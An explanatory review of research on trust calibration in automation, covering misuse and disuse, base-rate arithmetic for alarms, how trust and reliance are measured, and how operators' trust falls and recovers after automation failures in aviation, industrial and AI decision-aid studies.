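# Trust calibration in automation: predicting when operators lose confidence in AI systems, with evidence from aviation, healthcare and defence

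## What does it mean to trust automation the right amount?

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to what the system can do. The idea comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and is now applied to autopilots, hospital alarms, weapons systems and AI models that recommend diagnoses. An operator is anyone who uses or supervises an automated system and can accept, check or override it. Many of these systems are decision aids, which provide alerts or recommendations but leave the final decision to a person.

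Suppose an operator works nights at a gas storage plant, where a decision aid monitors the sensors and raises an alert when a reading looks like a leak. One rainy night, it raises an alert. Of the previous twelve alerts, eleven were false and one was a real leak, so the operator reasonably thinks this one is probably false too. Whether it is also reasonable to stay indoors depends on facts not yet given, such as how much trouble it is to go and check and how much damage a leak would do.

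### Trust, reliability and reliance

Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) brought together research on trust between people and trust in machines. Its widely used definition describes trust as the attitude that an agent, such as a colleague or a machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

A machine's reliability is how often it does its task correctly under stated conditions, and an engineer can measure it without involving an operator. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, warns that people often confuse a machine's measurable trustworthiness with the trust a particular user has in it.

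Reliance is a behaviour: an operator relies on a leak detector by acting on its alerts (compliance) or by not checking the pipes while it gives none (reliance on silence). Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain, borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may have enough self-confidence to prefer doing the job by hand. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have little trust in a system and still have to use it.

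Researchers differ on how to separate trust from reliance. Some define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and Sheridan's definition includes the propensity to use the machine. A definition that includes use wrongly counts operators as trusting an aid when they follow it only because the rules require it. Trust and reliance generally rise together, but Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, report that the strength of the link varies widely, so trust scales and reliance scores cannot substitute for each other.

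### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described two ways reliance on automation can go wrong. Misuse is relying on it when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so undermined the controllers' benefits.

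Disuse can also be fatal. Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, describes a 1987 train collision near Baltimore that killed 15 people. Investigators found tape around the warning whistle in the locomotive cab, and train crews sometimes muffled such whistles because the noise annoyed them. Parasuraman and Riley would not blame only the crews. They also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for its effect on the people who have to run it, and they argue that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

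Judging whether an operator should rely on automation requires a standard. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), takes one from decision theory, in which a rational operator relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. The report also describes experiments in which similar tasks led people to rely on an aid too much in some cases and too little in others. Participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one study, they first saw the result from a "contrast detector". They erred on 27% of the slides where the detector was wrong and on 13% of those where it was right, so the wrong results seem to have misled them. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid instead of checking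 for oneself.

In the other studies, participants saw the detector's verdict only after giving their own answers. At the end, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the detector's. Among those who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own. The studies also differ in other ways, since judging a slide is a different task from betting on a whole batch, and some of the errors in the first study would have happened without any aid. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply trust machines too much, or too little.

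### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is one of three properties Lee and See use to describe the match between trust and capability. It measures how closely a person's trust in the automation corresponds to what the automation can do. On a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, over-trust above it and under-trust below. Lee and See call under-trust "distrust", but *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, cites evidence that distrust is a separate attitude and not just the low end of trust.

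Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the leak detector is right 95% of the time in dry weather and 65% in rain, and that it rains half the time. An operator who always trusts it as if it were right 80% of the time has the average exactly correct. The same operator under-trusts it on every dry night and over-trusts it on every wet one. When large changes in capability produce small changes in trust, or none, resolution is poor. (The percentages are a convenience. Trust does not come in the same units as an error rate.)

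Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. When functional specificity is high, the operator trusts the detector on pipe joints, where it does well, and doubts it on valves, where it does badly; when it is low, the operator trusts the whole system equally. When temporal specificity is high, trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment, including when a change of context alters what it can do; when it is low, trust reflects only long-run changes. The properties overlap in practice, and the operator who ignores the rain shows both poor resolution and low temporal specificity. Safety depends on how much the operator trusts the detector on a particular valve on a particular wet night, which an average over the year can hide.

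### Where trust comes from, and how fast it moves

Two operators using the same detector may start with different levels of trust in it. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies in a paper also titled *Trust in automation*, and sorted the sources of variation into dispositional, situational and learned trust.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which exists before any contact with a particular system. Personality, age and culture all influence it. It changes more slowly than other kinds of trust, though *Remotely seeing is believing*, a study of trust in cyber-physical systems, notes that long experience can shift it. People with a trusting disposition can still notice automation's failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for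 low scorers, when the automation's reliability stayed constant. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular machine.

Situational trust depends on current circumstances, such as the weather, the difficulty of the task, and the operator's workload or mood. It can change within minutes, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the machine's performance. An operator who is calm at midnight may trust the same detector differently at 3 a.m., when two other alarms are sounding.

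Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* divides it into an initial part, which the operator brings from training, reputation or a manual, and a dynamic part, which forms during use. The dynamic part usually builds over many encounters, but a single failure can change it abruptly. Calibration depends heavily on this part because it is based on evidence of the machine's actual performance. A new operator has little of that evidence and must rely on disposition and hearsay.

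### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

Operators can easily misread the evidence they get from alerts. Signal detection theory, the standard account of how people and machines distinguish events from background noise, sorts the outcomes into four kinds. The aid can alert to a real danger (a hit), fail to alert to one (a miss), alert when there is no danger (a false alarm), or correctly stay silent. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous.

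Say that 10 of every 1,000 suspicious readings at the gas plant come from leaks. The aid catches 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless readings.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No leak | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Of 108 alerts, 9 are real, which is about 8%, or one in twelve. The false alarms win by numbers: a tenth of a very large group is bigger than nine tenths of a very small one. In general, with base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*,

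share of alerts that are real = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

An operator who expects each alert to be false is well calibrated about alerts. The same operator should be very confident that there is no leak when the aid is silent, since a leak is present during only one in 892 silent readings.

It would be fair to call this aid "90% accurate", since it catches 90% of leaks, passes 90% of harmless readings and gets 900 of the 1,000 cases right. But none of those figures is the chance that a given alert is real, which also depends on how common leaks are. If one reading in ten were a leak, half of the aid's alerts would be right, and if every second reading were a leak, 90% would be. An aid that never alerted would get 990 of the 1,000 cases right, because only 10 are leaks.

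Cazares describes this as a gap between developers, who ask what share of threats set off an alarm, and operators, who ask what share of alarms are real threats. In her example, a cargo scanner catches 90 of 100 threats and wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 harmless items, so 15% of its alarms are real. When the 590 flagged items go through a second scanner, 81% of its alarms are real. The second scanner is somewhat better, but most of the improvement comes from the base rate, which the first scanner has raised from 1% to 15%. On the unsorted cargo, only about one in five of the second scanner's alarms would be real. However, the two scanners together miss 12 threats, while the first alone missed 10.

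The same arithmetic applies to collision alarms in cars. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed that because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming. Parasuraman and Riley say false alarms are a common cause of disuse and often result from people setting an alarm's threshold without considering the base rate.

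### What the stakes add

Whether an operator should respond to an alert depends on the chance that it is real and on the costs of missing a leak and of checking a false alarm. Suppose one alert in twelve is real, a missed leak costs $50,000, and sending a technician costs $100. Responding to all twelve alerts wastes $1,100 on eleven visits but catches the one leak. The operator should therefore send someone every time, while correctly believing that there is probably no leak.

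If the only available response is to shut the plant down, at $10,000 a time, acting on twelve alerts wastes $110,000 to prevent a $50,000 loss. The operator should therefore not shut down on an alert alone, but should if the leak would cost $500,000. In each case, the operator should act when the chance that the alert is real exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the cost of a needless response and *M* is the cost of a miss. For the shutdown and the $50,000 leak, that threshold is about 17%.

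Costs also decide how sensitive the aid ought to be. Raising its threshold might leave it catching 7 leaks in 10 and wrongly flagging only 20 harmless readings, so that about a quarter of its alerts are real. Over 1,000 readings, counting missed leaks at $50,000 each and needless responses, the totals are:

| Policy | Technician visit ($100) | Shutdown ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alert | $500,000 | $500,000 |
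| Act on every alert, original setting | $59,900 | $1,040,000 |
| Act on every alert, stricter setting | $152,000 | $350,000 |

The setting that gives more false alarms is much better than the other when checking an alarm takes little effort, but it is worse than having no aid when responding takes a lot of effort.

The same reasoning applies when the machine stays silent. Checking after all 892 silent readings would find one leak and waste $89,100 on the other visits. Leaving the pipes unchecked is therefore sensible if a leak costs $50,000 but complacent if it costs $500,000, even though the machine is equally reliable in both cases.

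This standard conflicts with one that is common in experiments. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition under which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly, so accepting wrong advice is over-reliance. By that definition, an operator who rightly shuts down on every alert to prevent $500,000 leaks over-relies 99 times in 1,000 readings. The definition makes sense when people have their own evidence for catching the machine's mistakes, but otherwise it counts them as over-relying even when they could not have known the advice was wrong.

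The right amount of trust also depends on what else needs the operator's attention. The National Academies' report cites an argument that people may be right to rely on an AI system that does a task worse than they would, if this frees them for something more important. The report also warns that calibrated trust does not guarantee better results. If operator and machine tend to fail on the same cases, knowing when to doubt the machine does not help, because the operator has no better answer.

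These calculations all assume that someone can eventually tell whether the alert was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied trust calibration far beyond the problems where this holds. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail who asks an AI tool for a route. The tool correctly picks the shorter path, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and injures their head. The recommendation was accurate and the trust in it was warranted, but nobody had asked whether "shorter" was the right goal, or whether to turn back. They say calibration suits "small-world" problems, where the options, outcomes and aims are known. They argue that a better formal theory would not fix this, because such theories work only once someone has settled what the decision is about.

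The objection limits where the idea applies but doesn't refute it. A technician can check whether there is a gas leak. Medical diagnosis, which Benk and Sokol list among the fields where the idea has been stretched, is a mixed case. A biopsy can show whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour, but no test can determine whether a frail patient was right to refuse the operation.

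## How is trust measured, and does it match what operators do?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI by questionnaire. The most popular questionnaire is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has twelve statements, such as "the system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system", which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust.

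Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so researchers often reverse the five distrust ratings and average all twelve. Scharowski and colleagues tested whether this works for AI. They showed 1,485 people one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. Each person saw one system work properly and the other fail. In the failure videos, the car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian and the chatbot answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Ratings differed sharply between working and failing systems, as they should. But a statistical model that treated trust and distrust as one thing fitted the answers poorly. A model that separated them fitted better but still missed the target on one of the three measures of fit the researchers relied on.

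The National Academies recommend measuring distrust separately from trust because doubting a system that performs badly is different from suspecting that someone has hacked it. Averaging all twelve ratings hides cases where an operator thinks the system works well but is still suspicious of it.

Newer measures of trust in AI cover more than performance. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe a model that separates performance trust (whether the system seems to work reliably) from moral trust (whether it seems ethical and sincere). They also point out that many scales mix questions about the person's attitude, such as "Do you trust ChatGPT?", with questions about the system, such as "Is ChatGPT reliable?". Someone can think a system is reliable and still be unwilling to rely on it when a lot is at stake.

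Questionnaires are also hard to time. An operator responding to alarms cannot stop to rate twelve statements, so researchers either pause the task or wait until it ends. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave US Army aviators the Jian scale after each five-minute simulator trial. If an aviator lost trust for thirty seconds mid-trial and then regained it, the score might not show it. A single question is quicker to answer but is a cruder measure of something as complicated as trust.

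### What behaviour can and cannot reveal

Researchers can record behaviour without interrupting anyone. The difficulty is that each of the common measures can change while trust stays the same.

| Measure | What researchers record | How it can change without any change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often the final decision matches the advice | The operator would have reached the same answer alone |
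| Switching | How often the operator changes a first answer to match the advice | Time pressure leaves no chance to work out who is right |
| Overriding | How often the operator cancels the automation or takes over | A rule requires manual control in bad weather |
| Checking | How often the operator looks at the system or its raw data | Another task needs the operator's attention |
| Response time | How long the operator takes to act on an alert | The operator is busy when the alert sounds |

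Rules can change any of these measures: compliance will be 100% if the gas plant's managers require a visit after every alert.

Workload can make checking a misleading measure of trust. Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, describes two experiments in which people looked at an automated task less as their workload rose. Their trust ratings did not change in one experiment and fell in the other. A researcher who took less checking as a sign of more trust would have wrongly concluded that trust rose in both.

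Workload affects compliance too. The 17 aviators in the study by Ranes and colleagues handled four tasks at once, and a prompt to switch on automation appeared when their performance dropped. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Their trust scores did not predict whether they followed a prompt.

### Same agreement, different reliance

Even when agreement does reflect trust, it does not show whether the operator was right to agree. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two ratios to deal with this, which Raees and Papangelis describe in their review of 22 studies. The operator answers first, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. The ratios use only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

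relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice / all wrong first answers that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose two operators, Mara and Tom, each judge the same 100 sensor readings as "leak" or "no leak" before seeing the aid's verdict. Each operator's first answers are right on 70 readings, and the aid is right on 80. The operator and the aid are both right on 60 readings and both wrong on 10. Only the aid is right on 20, and only the operator is right on the other 10. Both operators keep their first answer whenever the aid agrees with it.

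| | Mara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts correct advice after starting wrong (20 cases) | 14 | 10 |
| Resists wrong advice after starting right (10 cases) | 9 | 5 |
| Relative AI reliance | 70% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 90% | 50% |
| Final answers that agree with the aid | 85 | 85 |
| Final answers that are right | 83 | 75 |

Both operators switch 15 times and end up agreeing with the aid on 85 readings. But Mara mostly switches when the aid is right, and does better than either she or the aid would alone. Tom does worse than the aid, and his switching is no better than chance. Someone who switches at random with probability *p* whenever they disagree with the aid will on average have a relative AI reliance of *p* and a relative self-reliance of 1 − *p*, so the two ratios add up to 100%, as Tom's do. Mara's add up to 160%, and the excess over 100% reflects her ability to tell good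 advice from bad.

Either ratio can mislead on its own. An operator who always switches to the AI's advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a less extreme case. Explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt correct advice than explanations that only listed the important features. However, people who saw examples were less likely to resist wrong advice than people who did not.

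The ratios count a missed leak and a needless visit as equally bad. They also require a first answer. Of the 22 studies, 20 collected one, but operators at work rarely give one because the alert is usually the first thing they notice. A more reliable aid also leaves fewer cases in which to measure how well operators resist wrong advice. Mara's 90% comes from only ten readings. If the aid were right 99% of the time, it would take 1,000 readings to produce ten pieces of wrong advice, and Mara's first answer would have been right on only some of those.

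### What studies of calibration can show

Calibration is harder to measure than trust or reliance because it requires comparing the person with the system. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 studies that tried to improve calibration and found three ways of making this comparison.

The most common way to measure trust calibration was to check whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. This shows whether they notice the difference, but not whether they trust either system the right amount, since they could over-trust both.

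Other researchers correlated trust with reliability, a method with a similar weakness. If a system is right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time in three conditions, and an operator expects 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation is perfect, but the operator over-trusts the system by 20 percentage points in every condition. In Lee and See's terms, these two methods come closer to measuring resolution than calibration.

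The third method compares people's behaviour with an ideal. In one experiment from the survey, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could hand any of the images to an aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out the ideal number to hand over. In one example, handing over 18 counted as over-trust and handing over 10 as under-trust. This method shows whether people trust the aid too much or too little, but Wischnewski and colleagues point out that participants may have handed over more images to save themselves work. The survey includes 18 papers with a behavioural measure of this kind.

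So a display reported to have "improved calibration" may only have moved trust ratings for good and bad systems further apart. The evidence is also limited because all the studies took place online or in laboratories, few recruited experts, and only two concerned medicine. The survey excluded many other medical papers because they aimed to raise trust regardless of what the system could do.

### How closely stated trust and behaviour go together

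Patton collected correlations between trust and reliance from studies that measured trust by questionnaire. The correlations averaged about 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in reliance. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the 0.71 came from an experiment with six participants. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) also found a low average correlation and concluded that more trusting people do not necessarily rely on automation more.

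That conclusion is about differences between people, so trust could still have a large effect on each of them. Two operators may give different ratings because one is more generous with high numbers, while both use the leak detector less when it starts to fail. Experiments that change the system's reliability are more informative about this effect, and in those trust and reliance tend to rise and fall together. Patton and Wickens found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. Patton also cites studies in which trust helped explain why people rely more on more reliable systems.

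The wording of the questions may matter as well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.425 between people's answers and how often they followed AI advice, well above Patton's average. Its questions measured how much people felt they relied on the system, which is closer to behaviour than trust is. Even so, the answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

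*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reports that people's reliance on an AI system fell less than their stated trust after the system made mistakes. Only one of the six studies it reviews deliberately introduced errors, so the finding comes from a single experiment. If this holds more widely, an operator who complains about a system after a failure may still be following its advice.

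Everett and colleagues describe mismatches in both directions between the trust people report and how they behave. Some people say they trust an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. In a study across several cultures, people said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, but advice from either changed their judgements by similar amounts.

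### Is trust the wrong thing to measure?

Some philosophers think people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, because trust depends on the other party having motives such as good will. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI as something they can trust, whether or not they should. They cite a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

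Benk and Sokol object on more practical grounds that relying on an AI system is a form of delegation, which is only one of many ways to handle uncertainty. People also follow rules, fall back on routines or proceed in small steps. An operator who doubts an alert might lower the pressure in the pipe and wait for another reading. An experiment that only allows people to accept or reject the advice would not record this. Benk and Sokol add that AI can change what its users want, and so change the standard for judging its advice.

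The National Academies criticise the field for neglecting organisations and goals. Most researchers assume that the person and the machine are working towards the same goal. In a military operation, an AI system may draw on far more information than a unit on the ground has, and recommend something that conflicts with the unit's own aims. The unit may then distrust the system even though it performs well, and making it more accurate would not solve the problem. The National Academies suggest also measuring cooperation, for example by testing whether team members will give up something of their own to help the team.

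These objections matter less when the choice is simple, such as whether to send a technician. Trust may still help explain what people do when they are free to choose. Hoff and Bashir suggested that trust and reliance are more weakly related when people have less freedom to decide, which would account for some of the low correlations.

An experiment by Patton let 155 students choose whether to use an automated aid. They watched a truck fill with packages and had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full, while also matching package codes. The aid told them when to dispatch and was right for 13 of 15 trucks. After trying the task with and without the aid, the students twice chose whether to have it on. Those who never chose it trusted it less than those who chose it once or twice. Self-confidence was more informative, as it was highest among students who never used the aid, lower among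 those who used it once, and lowest among those who used it both times. Making the matching task harder had no significant effect on their choices, though the students rated the harder version as only slightly more work.

However, the students rated their trust after choosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice. The result also conflicts with a study by Ranes and colleagues, in which aviators could switch on automation whenever they liked and their trust did not predict when they did. With only 17 aviators, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and it did not measure self-confidence. The aviators also used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, so they may not have noticed the difference during the five-minute trials.

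## What makes operators lose trust, and does it return?

Much of what researchers know about how trust changes comes from a simulated orange-juice plant. Lee and Moray (1992) had people run its pasteurisation process, in which they could set each of two pumps and a heater to automatic or manual control. Each operator completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021).

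Lee and Moray introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. According to *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report that adapted this research for pilots, a faulty pump delivered a different flow from the one it was set to. The error varied from moment to moment but averaged 15% to 35%, depending on the size of the fault.

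Trust rose gradually while the pumps worked and fell sharply after each fault. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of a fault were spread over several trials. After a brief fault, trust fell and then recovered. When a fault persisted, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

Operators were right to regain trust in the pump after a brief fault, because it was working again. Trusting a pump that is still faulty can also be reasonable if the fault is predictable. An operator who knows that a pump delivers 20% less than its setting can set it to 125 litres to get 100.

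In their 1994 study, Lee and Moray also measured self-confidence. People tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher. A model that combined the two ratings with each person's general preference for automatic or manual control accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how operators used the three automatic controllers. That is far more than the 2% implied by the average of the correlations Patton collected, probably in part because Lee and Moray followed each person over time.

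This pattern could prolong the loss of trust after a single fault. Suppose Mara and Tom both rate their trust in a pump at 7, and a fault lowers it to 5. Mara rates her self-confidence at 6, so she switches to manual control. Tom rates his at 4 and leaves the pump on automatic. If the controller then works perfectly, Tom's trust can recover because he sees it working, but Mara doesn't see this because she is running the pump herself. Lee and Moray found that trust did not fully recover when the automation improved, and this may be one reason. Alarms are different, since a leak detector keeps giving alerts whether or not anyone acts on them.

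### Which failures do the most damage?

Muir and Moray (1996), who also used a simulated pasteurisation plant, found that any sign of incompetence in a pump lowered trust, even when total output did not suffer. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same pump, but not to separate equipment.

Mistakes that look easy to avoid are especially damaging to trust. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), who gave people an automated aid for finding targets on a screen. In their first study, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. People who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall. They seem to have reasoned that an aid that misses obvious targets would be even worse at finding hidden ones. That inference is sensible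 about a person, but the tasks that are difficult for machines are often different from those that are difficult for people.

Familiarity can have a similar effect. Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz (1997) found that errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew, where their self-confidence was higher. Some of this drop is reasonable, because drivers who know the streets need the aid less, but their knowledge does not make the aid less accurate.

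Explanations can reduce the effect of an error on trust. Dzindolet and colleagues used their camouflaged-soldier task again in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003). Participants initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable aid. Telling them why it might make mistakes raised both trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted, so the explanation could cause over-trust as well as correct under-trust.

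The timing of failures also affects trust. Desai and colleagues (2013) had people drive a remote robot that became unreliable at different points in a run, and asked about their trust both during and after the run. Early failures reduced trust at the time, but the drop was largely absent from the questionnaire at the end, so using that questionnaire alone could have made early failures seem harmless. A bad start can also outweigh later improvement. In a 300-trial colour-identification task, trust fell among people whose aid improved from 50% to 100% reliability, as well as among those whose aid deteriorated from 100% to 50%.

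### False alarms and misses

Meyer (2001) distinguished compliance, which is acting on an aid's alerts, from reliance, which is assuming all is well while the aid is silent. Too many false alarms give people a reason to ignore alerts, and missed dangers give them a reason to check during silence, so the natural prediction is that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance.

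Experiments only partly support this. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task while an aid helped them monitor a system for faults. As predicted, misses reduced only reliance on silence. But false alarms reduced compliance as well as reliance on silence, and did more harm to overall performance. One possible reason is that a false alarm interrupts people, while a miss can go unnoticed. Madhavan and colleagues, however, found that misses and false alarms on easy trials had similar effects. Whether false alarms do more harm than misses matters in control towers and hospital wards, where false alerts are common.

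Researchers can also misjudge how operators should respond to an aid if they look only at its overall reliability. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) asked 130 people to look for threats in drone photographs while using a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred. At the start of each of 100 trials, a detector announced "danger" or "clear". Chung and Yang tested five levels of reliability, from 62% to 70%, by changing how many of the 100 trials contained a threat. At every level, the detector caught 80% of threats and wrongly flagged 40% of harmless scenes.

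| | 62% reliable | 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a threat | 10 | 50 |
| "Danger" alerts that were right | 8 of 44 (18%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| "Clear" signals that were right | 54 of 56 (96%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

People should therefore have complied much more with the "more reliable" detector's alarms and relied much less on its silence. They gave only one trust rating after each trial, which could not be right for both alarms and silence.

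Rumours can also interfere with what people learn from false alarms. Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) found that false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but that rumours counteracted this when they suggested false alarms were rarer than they really were.

### Is trust slow to gain and quick to lose?

Yang and colleagues tested this saying with 75 people. Each person looked at 150 pictures and then did 40 trials, choosing which of two pictures they had seen before. They answered, saw an aid's recommendation, answered again and learned whether their final answer was right. Then they rated their trust in the aid, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

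| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

A mistake by the aid lowered trust roughly three times as much as a correct recommendation raised it. Yang and colleagues cite similar results from earlier experiments, but those included only one or two failures each. In this experiment, the aid that was 70% accurate made 12 mistakes in 40 trials.

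So the saying is accurate as a description, but it does not mean that people overreact to failures. Suppose an aid has been right in 9 cases out of 10, and an operator judges its reliability by that proportion. Another success raises the estimate by 0.9 percentage points, to 10 out of 11, while a failure lowers it by 8.2 points, to 9 out of 11. The operator is right to lose confidence nine times as fast as they gain it, because a failure is a bigger surprise. For an aid that has been right in 7 cases out of 10, a failure should count a little more than twice as much as a success.

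By that rough standard, the threefold difference is about right for a mediocre aid and too small for a good one. The score-keeper should also react more unequally as the aid gets better, but Yang and colleagues found that reliability had no significant effect on the size of the changes in trust. Even so, trust ended higher for the more reliable aids, averaging 57 after the last trial for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

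People's reactions depended on how the trial ended, which is the clearer sign of poor calibration. When someone started with the right answer and the aid gave wrong advice, trust fell by 5.0 points if they finished with the wrong answer but only 3.7 if they finished with the right one. The aid had made the same mistake in both cases. An operator who judges an aid this way will be too forgiving of errors that happen to do no harm, which are the safest ones to learn from.

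### Do people forgive machines less than they forgive people?

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Those who had seen the model perform before choosing were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had watched it do better than they had. Most of Dzindolet and colleagues' participants made a similar choice with the contrast detector.

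This was a mistake, at least financially, because the model's forecasts were better on average. Participants who had not seen the model make errors were often willing to use it, so the experiments do not show a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people changed their estimates more when told that advice came from an algorithm than when told that the same advice came from a person. They call this algorithm appreciation, and it weakened when people were choosing between the algorithm and their own judgement. The two sets of results are compatible because Logg and colleagues mostly studied advice that people had not yet seen fail.

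Later experiments that compared reactions to human and machine errors have mostly supported the narrower claim. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) found that people used human and computer advice about equally at first, but that bad advice reduced their use of the computer more. Berger and colleagues (2021) found that people treated unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers alike, but treated them differently after seeing them make errors. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

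Other work suggests that the effect depends on the task and on what people expect. In *The dynamics of trust* (2000), Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had people run a pasteurisation plant and delegate a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases, and trust dropped quickly in each when the controller performed badly.

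*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026) found the opposite of algorithm aversion. Participants built block structures with guidance from either a person or a human-like robot, and the guide made a deliberate mistake in the second round. Trust fell more sharply after the person's mistake. However, participants had trusted the robot less to begin with, so they may have been less disappointed. The stakes also differed between the forecasting and block-building tasks, since a failed business forecast could cost participants money.

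### Why some people's trust changes differently

Averages can hide large differences in how people react. Chung and Yang sorted their 130 participants by how high their trust was and how well a statistical model could predict its changes. The largest group, 91 people, adjusted their trust gradually as the detector succeeded or failed. Chung and Yang call them "Bayesian decision makers", after the standard rule for updating beliefs from evidence. Another 25 were "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout, and 14 were "oscillators", whose trust swung widely.

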